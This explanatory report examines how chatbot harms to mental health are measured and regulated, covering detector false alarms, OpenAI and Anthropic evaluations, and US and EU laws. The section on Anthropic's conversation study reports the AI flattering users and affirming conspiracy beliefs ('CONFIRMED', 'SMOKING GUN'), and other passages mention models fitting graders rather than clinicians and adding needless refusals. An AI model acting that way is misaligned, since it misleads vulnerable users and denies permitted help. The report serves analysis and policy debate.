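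OpenAI's automated grading showed larger improvements than its clinicians' ratings did. On hard conversations about emotional reliance, the share of acceptable responses rose from 50.7% to 97.6% between the August and October versions of GPT-5, according to OpenAI's addendum to the system card. That is 95% fewer failures. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesired answers, though they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of judgments. The two comparisons start from different models, so their results needn't match. But OpenAI also uses the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, and a model may learn to satisfy those guides before it satisfies clinicians.

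### Why most alerts could be false

If 0.15% of users are at risk of suicide, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, only about 12% of its alerts are correct. Among 100,000 users, it flags 135 of the 150 at risk and about 1,000 of the other 99,850.

The detector makes few mistakes per person, but there are 666 people who aren't at risk for each one who is. A stricter detector gives fewer false alarms but may miss more people who are at risk, as these invented settings show.

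| Detector | Correct alerts | False alerts | People missed | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 135 | 999 | 15 | 12% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 135 | 100 | 15 | 57% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.02% | 75 | 20 | 75 | 79% |

The same arithmetic affects the prevalence estimates. The first detector flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. An analyst can correct for that, but an error of 0.05 percentage points in the assumed false positive rate would shift the estimate by more than a third. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of cases. It doesn't give the detector's error rates, so readers can't work out how uncertain the 0.15% is.

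How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. Anthropic's app shows a banner with helplines when a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, and Anthropic has the classifier respond to fiction about suicide too. A novelist who sees the banner by mistake loses a few seconds. A mistaken alert to a parent can do more harm. A teenager who wrote a dark short story might face an interrogation and stop confiding in anyone, and one with a violent parent might be in more danger.

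A company therefore has reason to set a much higher threshold for alerting parents than for showing a banner. That might explain some of the missing alerts in the audits of ChatGPT for Teens, though only OpenAI knows what threshold it set.

Having staff check each alert first would remove many of the false ones. But with a billion weekly users, the first detector would produce about 11.3 million alerts a week, and checking them at five minutes each would take about 27,000 full-time reviewers. These reviewers would read the private conversations of some ten million people a week who weren't at risk.

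The OpenAI staff who review conversations about planned violence may refer imminent threats to the police. As of August 2025, OpenAI didn't refer self-harm cases, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. False alarms are another argument for that policy. If police acted on every alert from the first detector, they would visit about seven people who weren't suicidal for each one who was.

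Account history can make alerts more reliable. If 5% of users with several recent flags are at risk, about 83% of the first detector's alerts in that group would be correct. This holds only if the detector's mistakes are independent. Often they won't be, because someone writing a crime novel may set it off every week. Relying on history also gives less protection to a person who mentions suicide for the first time.

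### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how often Claude might leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to judgments and actions that go against their values. They call this disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer app between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

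To protect privacy, the researchers used Clio, a system in which language models do the reading:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for several kinds of risk.
3. Opus 4.5 summarised the relevant behaviour, and software grouped similar summaries.
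4. A language model described each group, with illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

The most common severe risk was distortion of the user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. These ratings measure the potential for harm, because a conversation's effect usually can't be observed. Opus 4.5 also checked for signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted in a way that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it.

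One group of conversations resembled the delusional spirals in donated transcripts. Users presented technical glitches or coincidences as evidence of a conspiracy, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. In most groups with moderate or severe distortion of beliefs, the distortion worsened as the conversation went on. These conversations came from a random sample of one week's use, not from people who had reported harm.

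The rates varied greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use. An app that people use mainly for company could therefore have a much higher average rate than Claude, even with the same model. These figures count conversations, while OpenAI's count users per week, so comparing them doesn't show which company's users are worse off.

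The check on the ratings was lenient. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would pass that check for everything except the severe cases. For a rate as low as 0.076%, the important number is how often the model rates a harmless conversation severe, which agreement within one level does little to measure. The screening step also dropped just over 10% of relevant conversations, which would make the rates slightly too low. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise.

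Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited period, so the researchers studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but a new model alone wouldn't explain a rise that took several months. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

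The people giving feedback may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people press thumbs down over broken code, so personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. Users may also have become more open about their problems. Classifying a random sample of all conversations every month, before deletion, would remove the doubt about who gives feedback.

Users gave a thumbs up to these risky conversations more often than to the average one. They also did so more often when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A developer that trains a model to earn approval could therefore make it worse in the cases that users don't recognise as harmful.

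Sharma and colleagues tested part of this with a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and helps steer training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and had the model choose among up to 32 replies to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as the replies overall. That is better than the raw feedback would suggest, but it means this part of training wouldn't correct the problem.

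The study treats every conversation separately because privacy restrictions kept the researchers from following people across sessions. Even with access to a company's own data, they couldn't tell whether someone who asked Claude to confirm a conspiracy came back another day.

### What two system cards report

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 came out within three days of each other in September 2026. The table compares how the two cards cover the subjects most relevant to long and repeated conversations.

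| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm conversations | Difficult cases in which no single message reveals the danger | A simulated user who follows a persona and tactics written by staff |
| Length | No number of turns in the description | No number of turns in the description |
| Version tested | The model alone, and with safety information from other conversations | The model alone, and with the app's instructions |
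| Earlier conversations | Included in some tests | Not mentioned in the description |
| Emotional reliance | A separate score for users under 18 | No separate score in the mental health section |
| Result on self-harm | Significantly better than earlier models | 60% appropriate for the model alone, 94% with the app's instructions |

OpenAI's tests come closer to measuring failures across multiple sessions because they include the safety summaries. Anthropic's tests make it easier to see how much the product's instructions contribute. Neither company's description of its tests would let an outsider judge whether a safeguard lasts for 200 messages.

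Anthropic's published margins of error are wide, at ±14 percentage points around the 60% and ±7 around the 94%. If these are 95% intervals, each corresponds to about 45 independent conversations. Claude Fable 5, the previous model, scored 100% with the app's instructions. Even with no failures in 45 conversations, its true failure rate could be nearly 7%, so the newer model's 94% may not be a real decline.

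The same score may also mean something different in the next system card. OpenAI cautions against comparing results across cards because its policies, graders and test cases change. Anthropic also updates its tests, and reruns older models so that the scores within each table are comparable. Updating tests makes sense once models score close to 100%, but it leaves no continuous record. Each company could keep a few hundred test cases unchanged and secret, and run every new model on them alongside the newer tests.

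Outside checks are uneven. According to Anthropic's card, a contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. The card's mental health section mentions only reviews by the company's own policy experts. OpenAI involved more than 170 clinicians in its October 2025 work, and some of them rated responses, but they were helping the company apply and improve its own approach.

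Independent reviewers may assess different problems than developers do. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) appeared less than three weeks after OpenAI announced those improvements. It rated chatbots an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers seeking mental health support, though it noted better handling of explicit suicide and self-harm content. Both the rating and OpenAI's figures could be right, because the figures cover emergencies and emotional reliance, while the assessment also considered lasting conditions such as anxiety.

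### Releasing a model without a pass mark

OpenAI tests its models without the product's other safeguards to make sure their underlying behaviour "meets our safety bar", but its description of the self-harm tests doesn't give a number for that bar. Anthropic's section on mental health also doesn't state a score below which the company would hold a model back.

Both companies have more formal thresholds for other dangers. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as having reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which requires safeguards even when only employees use the model. Anthropic has defined levels for help with chemical and biological weapons. For mental health, the companies instead consider test results as part of a judgment that readers can't reconstruct. When Claude Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, Anthropic released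 it after largely dealing with the problem through the app's instructions.

That may have been reasonable for people who use Claude's own app. Other companies build products on the API, and Anthropic encourages them to add similar protections. Someone using a small companion app won't know whether its developer has added them.

Clinicians who disagree on a quarter of replies will struggle to agree on a pass mark. A simpler rule would require a new model to do no worse than the one it replaces, but applying it takes larger tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 94% to 89%, a company needs about 480 conversations with each model, roughly ten times the number implied by Anthropic's margins of error. At the costs reported for VERA-MH, a large developer could easily afford this.

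Long studies can take more time than the release schedule allows. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November, less than ten weeks later. A team studying how three months of using Fable 5.1 affects people can't finish before the company decides whether to release its successor. Tests that take an afternoon can influence every release, so decision-makers have those results available, whatever they think of the longer studies.

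Fixing one problem can create another. In Anthropic's single-message tests, the app's instructions cut Fable 5.1's harmful responses across all subjects from 5.33% to 0.47%, but raised refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects from zero to 0.34%. Even this small increase matters when there are many harmless requests. If people sent 1,000 of them for each harmful one, the instructions would cause about 70 needless refusals for every harmful response they prevented. Real requests are probably easier than the test cases, so the true ratio could be quite different.

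Seventy refusals might still be acceptable if most go to people who can rephrase a homework question, but not if many go to people in crisis. A single refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, and a team rewarded for reducing harmful responses may not hear about the refusals. Training can involve a similar trade-off, as Anthropic found with warmth and sycophancy.

### Break reminders and crisis banners

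By October 2025, ChatGPT had break reminders, wider access to crisis hotlines, and routing to safer models. The figures OpenAI published with them describe ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether a reminder got anyone to stop for the night. The GPT-6 Astra card lists break prompts among the protections for teenagers, but its scores for users under 18 also measure how the model responds.

Anthropic describes in detail its crisis banner, which draws on a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. It doesn't report how many people who saw the banner contacted a helpline.

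A reminder could easily have no effect. Users may dismiss it without reading it, or close the long chat and open another, which would lower the count of long sessions and make the reminder appear to work. It could also do some harm if someone awake at 3 a.m. already feels that other people are tired of them and takes the reminder as a sign that the chatbot is too.

The company could test this by showing the reminder after one hour to a random half of consenting adults and after two hours to the rest. It would count how many in each group stopped using all chats for at least eight hours, and ask a sample the next day how they had slept. Withholding the help banner from a random group would be unacceptable, but the company could compare two designs by counting how many people open a helpline's page. It would also need to ask some of them later, with their permission, whether they had reached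 anyone, because people can open the page without getting help.

Finding that its reminders had no effect would also be useful to a company. It could then stop counting them as a safeguard and try something else, such as making the chatbot less likely to prolong the conversation.

### Who gets to see the data

Companies cite privacy as their main reason for restricting what people can learn from conversations, and it is a good reason. Chats contain diagnoses, affairs and the names of other people who never consented, and such details are hard to remove reliably from long histories. Numbers about rare events are also easy to misread, as the false-alarm calculation shows.

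Researchers outside the companies have repeatedly been unable to get information they needed. For example, they couldn't find out which model had written ChatGPT's replies or why a parent never received an alert. When a company publishes results, it has usually chosen the question, defined harm and supplied the grader, and nobody else can reproduce its figures.

Privacy is a much stronger reason to withhold transcripts than to withhold aggregate statistics. A table of failure rates by conversation length, model version and month would not identify anyone if the company left out very small groups. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and definitions, so OpenAI or Google could use them to classify its own users' conversations and release only the counts. An independent auditor working inside the company could check the labels on a sample of conversations from users who had consented.

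Following people across sessions is more sensitive, but ChatGPT's safety summaries already link separate conversations. OpenAI could use similar links to count how many users show signs of suicidal planning in one week, four weeks or ten, without researchers reading any chats. People who accept such links for their own protection haven't necessarily agreed to research, so OpenAI would have to ask for their consent.

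## What regulators ask for and what the evidence can supply

Unless a law requires otherwise, each company decides how much outsiders can learn about its chatbot. American states have begun to write such laws. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by a commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws.

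Virginia's legislators sent two bills to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study. The commission found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but still recommended legislation. It also found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing for commercial chatbots.

### Why Virginia's commission would act now

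JCOTS bases its argument on the history of social media. Companies made voluntary commitments that often failed, they kept their data to themselves, and after many years researchers still disagree about the effect on mental health. A 2019 review of more than 80 reviews and studies found a small negative correlation between teenagers' use of digital technology and their wellbeing, though much of the research was weak. The reviewer and colleagues still advised the British government that extreme harm to some children justified a response. They said that harm to individuals had justified action on other unsafe products, and JCOTS applies the same reasoning to chatbots.

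This is a good argument for requiring information, but a weaker one for any particular safeguard. A few well-documented deaths can show that a product is sometimes dangerous, but not that a pop-up message would have prevented them.

Many of JCOTS's proposals are for collecting information. Operators would file a risk assessment with the state's behavioural health department, report adverse incidents (including inappropriate replies to people in crisis) and submit a yearly summary of users' complaints. Virginia's local mental health agencies would record crises associated with digital harms. After a year, JCOTS would review how useful the data was.

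The agencies' records may be the most valuable part, because they don't depend on the companies and could include people a chatbot's classifier missed. But they would share a weakness of the Vanderbilt hospital records, which mention a chatbot only if a clinician wrote about it. Asking every patient the same question about chatbot use would help. JCOTS also acknowledges that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law.

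One of the two Virginia bills, SB 796, would have required large operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent. Current measurement methods fall well short of what that would take. Researchers usually measure dependence with questionnaires. OpenAI uses software to estimate emotional attachment from chats, but hasn't published how often the software is wrong.

The bill would also have required operators to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours when a user showed signs of a crisis. Because so few users are suicidal in a given week, most of these notifications could be false alarms even with a fairly accurate detector.

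### California's count of crisis referrals

California's governor signed SB 243, the state's first companion chatbot law, on 13 October 2025. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025).

JCOTS reports a concern that such exemptions may cover mainstream chatbots. That would leave a large gap, because in British survey data that JCOTS cites, only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship.

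Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring suicidal users to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year how many referral notices they issued, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

Notices are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk of suicide, and each person flagged gets one notice. The first company's detector catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it reports about 11,300 notices. The second company's detector catches half and wrongly flags 0.02%, so it reports about 950. The second company missed 750 at-risk users and the first missed 150, yet the lower count makes it seem that the second has far fewer suicidal users.

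A reader could interpret the counts if the companies also reported their number of users and their detectors' error rates. But SB 243 limits the yearly report to a list of items that includes neither figure. OpenAI answered Common Sense Media's audit with a similar total, the number of hotline resources it had displayed to teenagers, which is hard to interpret for the same reason.

An earlier version of the bill went further, according to a 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis. It would have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user expressed them or the chatbot prompted them, and to undergo regular third-party audits. The number of times the chatbot prompted suicidal thoughts would have been a count of its failures, and the signed law requires nothing equivalent.

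SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that the law doesn't specify which methods qualify. Clinicians have questionnaires for this, but a chatbot company mostly has to infer risk from what people happen to type. A company could reasonably claim that almost any published classifier is evidence-based.

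### What an inspector can learn about a break reminder

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, imposes a similar duty to detect suicidal users and refer them to help, according to Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. Operators must also tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. *Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. For users the operator knows are minors, SB 243 combined the same notice with a reminder to take a break, also every three hours.

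To check the Californian rule, an inspector could register 20 accounts as 15-year-olds, chat on each for just over three hours and save the screens. This would take about 60 hours. If all 20 accounts show the reminder, she can be 95% confident that it is missing from less than about 14% of such chats.

The law doesn't define a continuing interaction, so anyone checking compliance must first decide whether one ends when a teenager opens a new chat after two hours or stops for ten minutes to eat. Common Sense Media's testers saw no reminders in three-hour sittings spread over several chats. That would violate the rule if the whole sitting counts as one interaction, but not if each new chat restarts the count.

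Even if the reminder that users are talking to an AI appears every time, the inspector still doesn't know whether anyone stopped chatting and went to bed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this. His theory is plausible, but a user may close the message without reading it or move to another company's app.

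The wording of both laws allows a randomised trial of different reminder times. A reminder must appear "at least every three hours", so an operator could show it after one hour to half of the participants and after three hours to the rest, and still comply.

Only an operator could easily run this trial. If one user in 200 chats for three hours on a given evening, an operator with a million young users would have 5,000 such users, while a university study of 1,000 volunteers would have five.

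Comparing states whose laws start on different dates is a weaker alternative, because each law usually introduces crisis protocols and disclosures along with the reminders, and a company may change its app for the whole country at once.

Lawmakers and regulators have also proposed different intervals for reminders. JCOTS suggests two hours for all users, while two bills in Congress would require a reminder to minors after three hours. China's internet regulator proposed two hours of continuous use in draft rules of December 2025, which also required providers to assess users' dependence. The trials described so far don't show that either interval is better.

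### Risk assessments and audits under Adam's Law

California's governor signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. OpenAI publicly supported the law that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements begin on 1 July.

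California may have no break reminder rule for the first half of 2027. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes SB 243's special protections for minors, including the three-hour reminder, and does not delay that deletion.

From July, operators that let children use their companion chatbots will have to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. They must summarise their tests, describe their methods, and justify any decision to use only public benchmarks. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. The table shows what it would take to check some of the law's requirements.

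| Requirement for users under 18 | What someone has to measure | Whether a method exists |
|---|---|---|
| At most one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits | Time on all of the operator's companion chatbots | Yes, for one account. A second account or another company's app would escape |
| No excessive praise or flattery | Whether praise is out of proportion to the context | Partly. Human graders often disagree about sycophancy |
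| Memory off by default, with an exception from age 16 if guardrails are effective | Whether safeguards weaken when the chatbot remembers earlier chats | Early tests only, and no agreed standard |
| A risk assessment for each "covered harm" | Harm caused by using the chatbot | Tests can score replies, but researchers haven't shown that the scores predict harm |

The time limits are much stricter than a reminder. A two-hour limit would have affected Adam Raine if his parents' figure of 3.7 hours a day is right and the software had known his age. No one knows whether it would have helped him. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, adults who used ChatGPT heavily each day gained no more from stopping than light users did.

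The exception for older teenagers addresses long-term use. An operator may turn memory on by default only with effective guardrails against the "degradation of the operator's child safety measures". The operator could prevent memory from extending earlier conversations on dangerous subjects, or limit conversations with many turns. To test these guardrails, the operator could send the same risky request after the same earlier conversations, once with memory on and once with it off. The law allows a chatbot to keep information needed for a child's safety, so an operator could block the memory of a delusion and still keep a warning about suicide.

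Under the definition of harm, psychological harm counts only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable "to a reasonable child". If courts take this to mean an ordinary child, an assessment could, like a randomised trial, miss a chatbot that is harmless to most teenagers but dangerous to one who is becoming psychotic. The definition of physical harm, which would include self-harm, has no such wording.

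### What the auditors will see

An outside auditor must examine each operator by 1 January 2029, or before its first companion chatbot becomes public if that is later, and then every two years. The auditor reports whether the operator has set and followed policies that comply with the law, and describes the tests of the operator's protective measures.

The auditor has a right to the necessary documents, but the law doesn't expressly grant access to the model or to chat records. It also sets no minimum length for test conversations. A company that tested only 20-turn chats might pass the audit, although many of the reported harms developed over hundreds of messages.

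According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft would have required the attorney general to adopt standards for auditors and procedures for their assessments by 2028. The signed law omits this requirement. Whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027 determines which version of the law's audit section applies, including the rules on auditors' independence.

A company could release about ten models in the two years between audits if it kept up the pace of Anthropic's latest release, which came less than ten weeks after the previous one. A new model needs an earlier audit only if the operator's own assessment shows an increased risk to children.

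A small test is unlikely to show that. Anthropic's margins of error imply about 45 conversations for each model. With a test of that size, a company would detect a fall in appropriate responses from 94% to 89% only about one time in eight. A developer could therefore avoid an extra audit without hiding anything, by testing too few conversations.

The public will get a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general will get a fuller summary and can obtain the full report only for cause, and the report stays confidential after that. Researchers will probably be unable to recalculate a failure rate or compare two companies.

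Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need no audit until 2032. The exemption spares start-ups an expense, but it probably covers most dedicated companion apps, whose safeguards seem to be weaker than those of general-purpose chatbots. JCOTS cites a study of 25 chatbots in simulated teenage health emergencies, in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time.

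### What federal agencies have asked

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, can order companies to provide information for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test and monitor chatbots for negative effects before and after release, and how they make money from users' engagement. The answers could show what each company measures and what it found, which no outside audit can do.

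In August 2026, JCOTS listed the orders but had no findings to report. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* describes a January 2026 request for the FTC's internal assessments of harm to children and its communications with the companies. The request came from a law firm that had represented a bereaved mother. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports a separate FTC investigation into risks to consumers, confirmed in September 2026. The FTC declined to give further details, so the investigation may or may not cover long conversations.

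The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand clinical evidence for a chatbot only if it is a medical device, which depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression may need to run a trial, while a company whose general assistant is used every evening by depressed people may not. Adam's Law relies on this distinction by requiring operators to stop companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless the FDA regulates them for that purpose. An FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI.

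### Testing and researcher access in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious, and it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks. The act also bans some manipulative systems that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. To enforce that ban against a chatbot, a regulator would need evidence of the chatbot's effects on people, which the disclosure rule does not provide.

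Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that the act depends mainly on companies assessing themselves. The company chooses the method, decides what counts as harmful behaviour and publishes the result without outside confirmation. Belli says the same of SB 53, California's law on advanced AI developers.

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, gives approved researchers the right to request internal data to study risks to society. This right applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot that searches the web might qualify as a search engine. Even then, it isn't clear that researchers could get data on private conversations unrelated to search, such as one about someone's marriage. Belli compares generative AI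 to social media before such rules, when the public had to trust the companies' own tests.

Privacy law has had more concrete effects so far. Italy fined the companion app Replika €5 million, partly over inadequate age checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). A privacy regulator can show that an app failed to check ages without knowing whether the app made anyone lonelier.

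### Whether to legislate before the evidence is in

Belli argues that outside audits should be compulsory because companies can withdraw voluntary access at any time. Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers studying its political advertising in 2021. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a public research tool, in 2024. Chatbots are even harder to study from outside because only the user and the company can see a conversation.

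Belli takes food safety as a model, where the law defines what "safe" means, the producer is responsible for it, and public authorities take samples. He co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team and worked on the European rules for researcher access, so he knows the problem well. He may also have a stake in the proposal, because he helped create VERA-MH, the kind of test that a legal duty might make standard.

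The comparison with food works for inspection, but not yet for defining what is safe. A laboratory can count the bacteria in a food sample, and doctors know roughly which amounts make people ill, but nobody knows how many flattering chatbot replies are dangerous, or to whom.

Setting a standard too early could therefore do harm. Suppose a legislature had required every chatbot in 2024 to pass the standard self-harm test of the time. GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, would have passed with its score of 100%, and OpenAI could have cited this in court. Developers would also have had a reason to keep training for that test. Adam's Law partly avoids these problems by requiring companies to explain their methods without prescribing one, though this makes their results harder to compare.

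According to a California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 1119, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network warned of disproportionate costs for start-ups. The cost objection is stronger for some requirements than for others. A round of simulated conversations with VERA-MH costs about $220, which any company can afford. Most start-ups could not afford a study that follows thousands of users for six months, so a public body would have to pay for it or the largest companies would have to run it.

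The privacy objection is more serious. Under Adam's Law, an operator must either determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. It must also keep some conversations about self-harm for at least three years, and a leak of those could be devastating. An auditor who uses test accounts doesn't need private chats, but measuring how common failures are requires data from real users' chats. Access could be limited to the chats of users who consent and to totals that identify nobody.

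Critics who would wait for causal evidence reasonably fear that a rule can hurt the people it is meant to protect. A parent may react violently to an alert, and a two-hour limit may cut off a teenager when they are most distressed. Adam's Law partly addresses the first danger by letting an operator skip notifying a parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm, but the operator has to judge that risk from a chat log.

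Waiting for more evidence is a problem because the companies control most of it. The largest are also among the few organisations that could recruit enough people for a trial of rare crises. Developers also have a legal reason not to study possible harms. Negligence claims depend partly on whether a harm was foreseeable, and a company that has studied a harm would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. If every company has to test, none of them gains an advantage by avoiding the research.

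Lawsuits are a poor substitute for a federal duty of care towards minors, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for. The paper notes that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and that its technology will probably survive under licence. The group would require safety evaluations with published results, and thinks such a law would probably have led OpenAI to catch ChatGPT for Teens' failure to recommend crisis help reliably. It is plausible that required evaluations would catch a fault that shows up in single prompts, but much less plausible that they would catch one that takes months to develop.

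The case for acting now is therefore strongest for requiring companies to collect and publish data that researchers can use to answer a question. A yearly count of crisis notices isn't enough, but researchers could use failure rates by conversation length if companies also published the number of conversations and the grader's error rate. Alerts to parents or the police need better evidence first, because a mistake can injure someone. Lawmakers could require companies to introduce these alerts in stages so that researchers can compare users with and without them.

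The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in Congress that JCOTS lists as introduced but not passed, would commission a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would also block states from passing laws on the subjects it covers. That could keep states from trying different rules during the study, leaving researchers with less variation between states to learn from.
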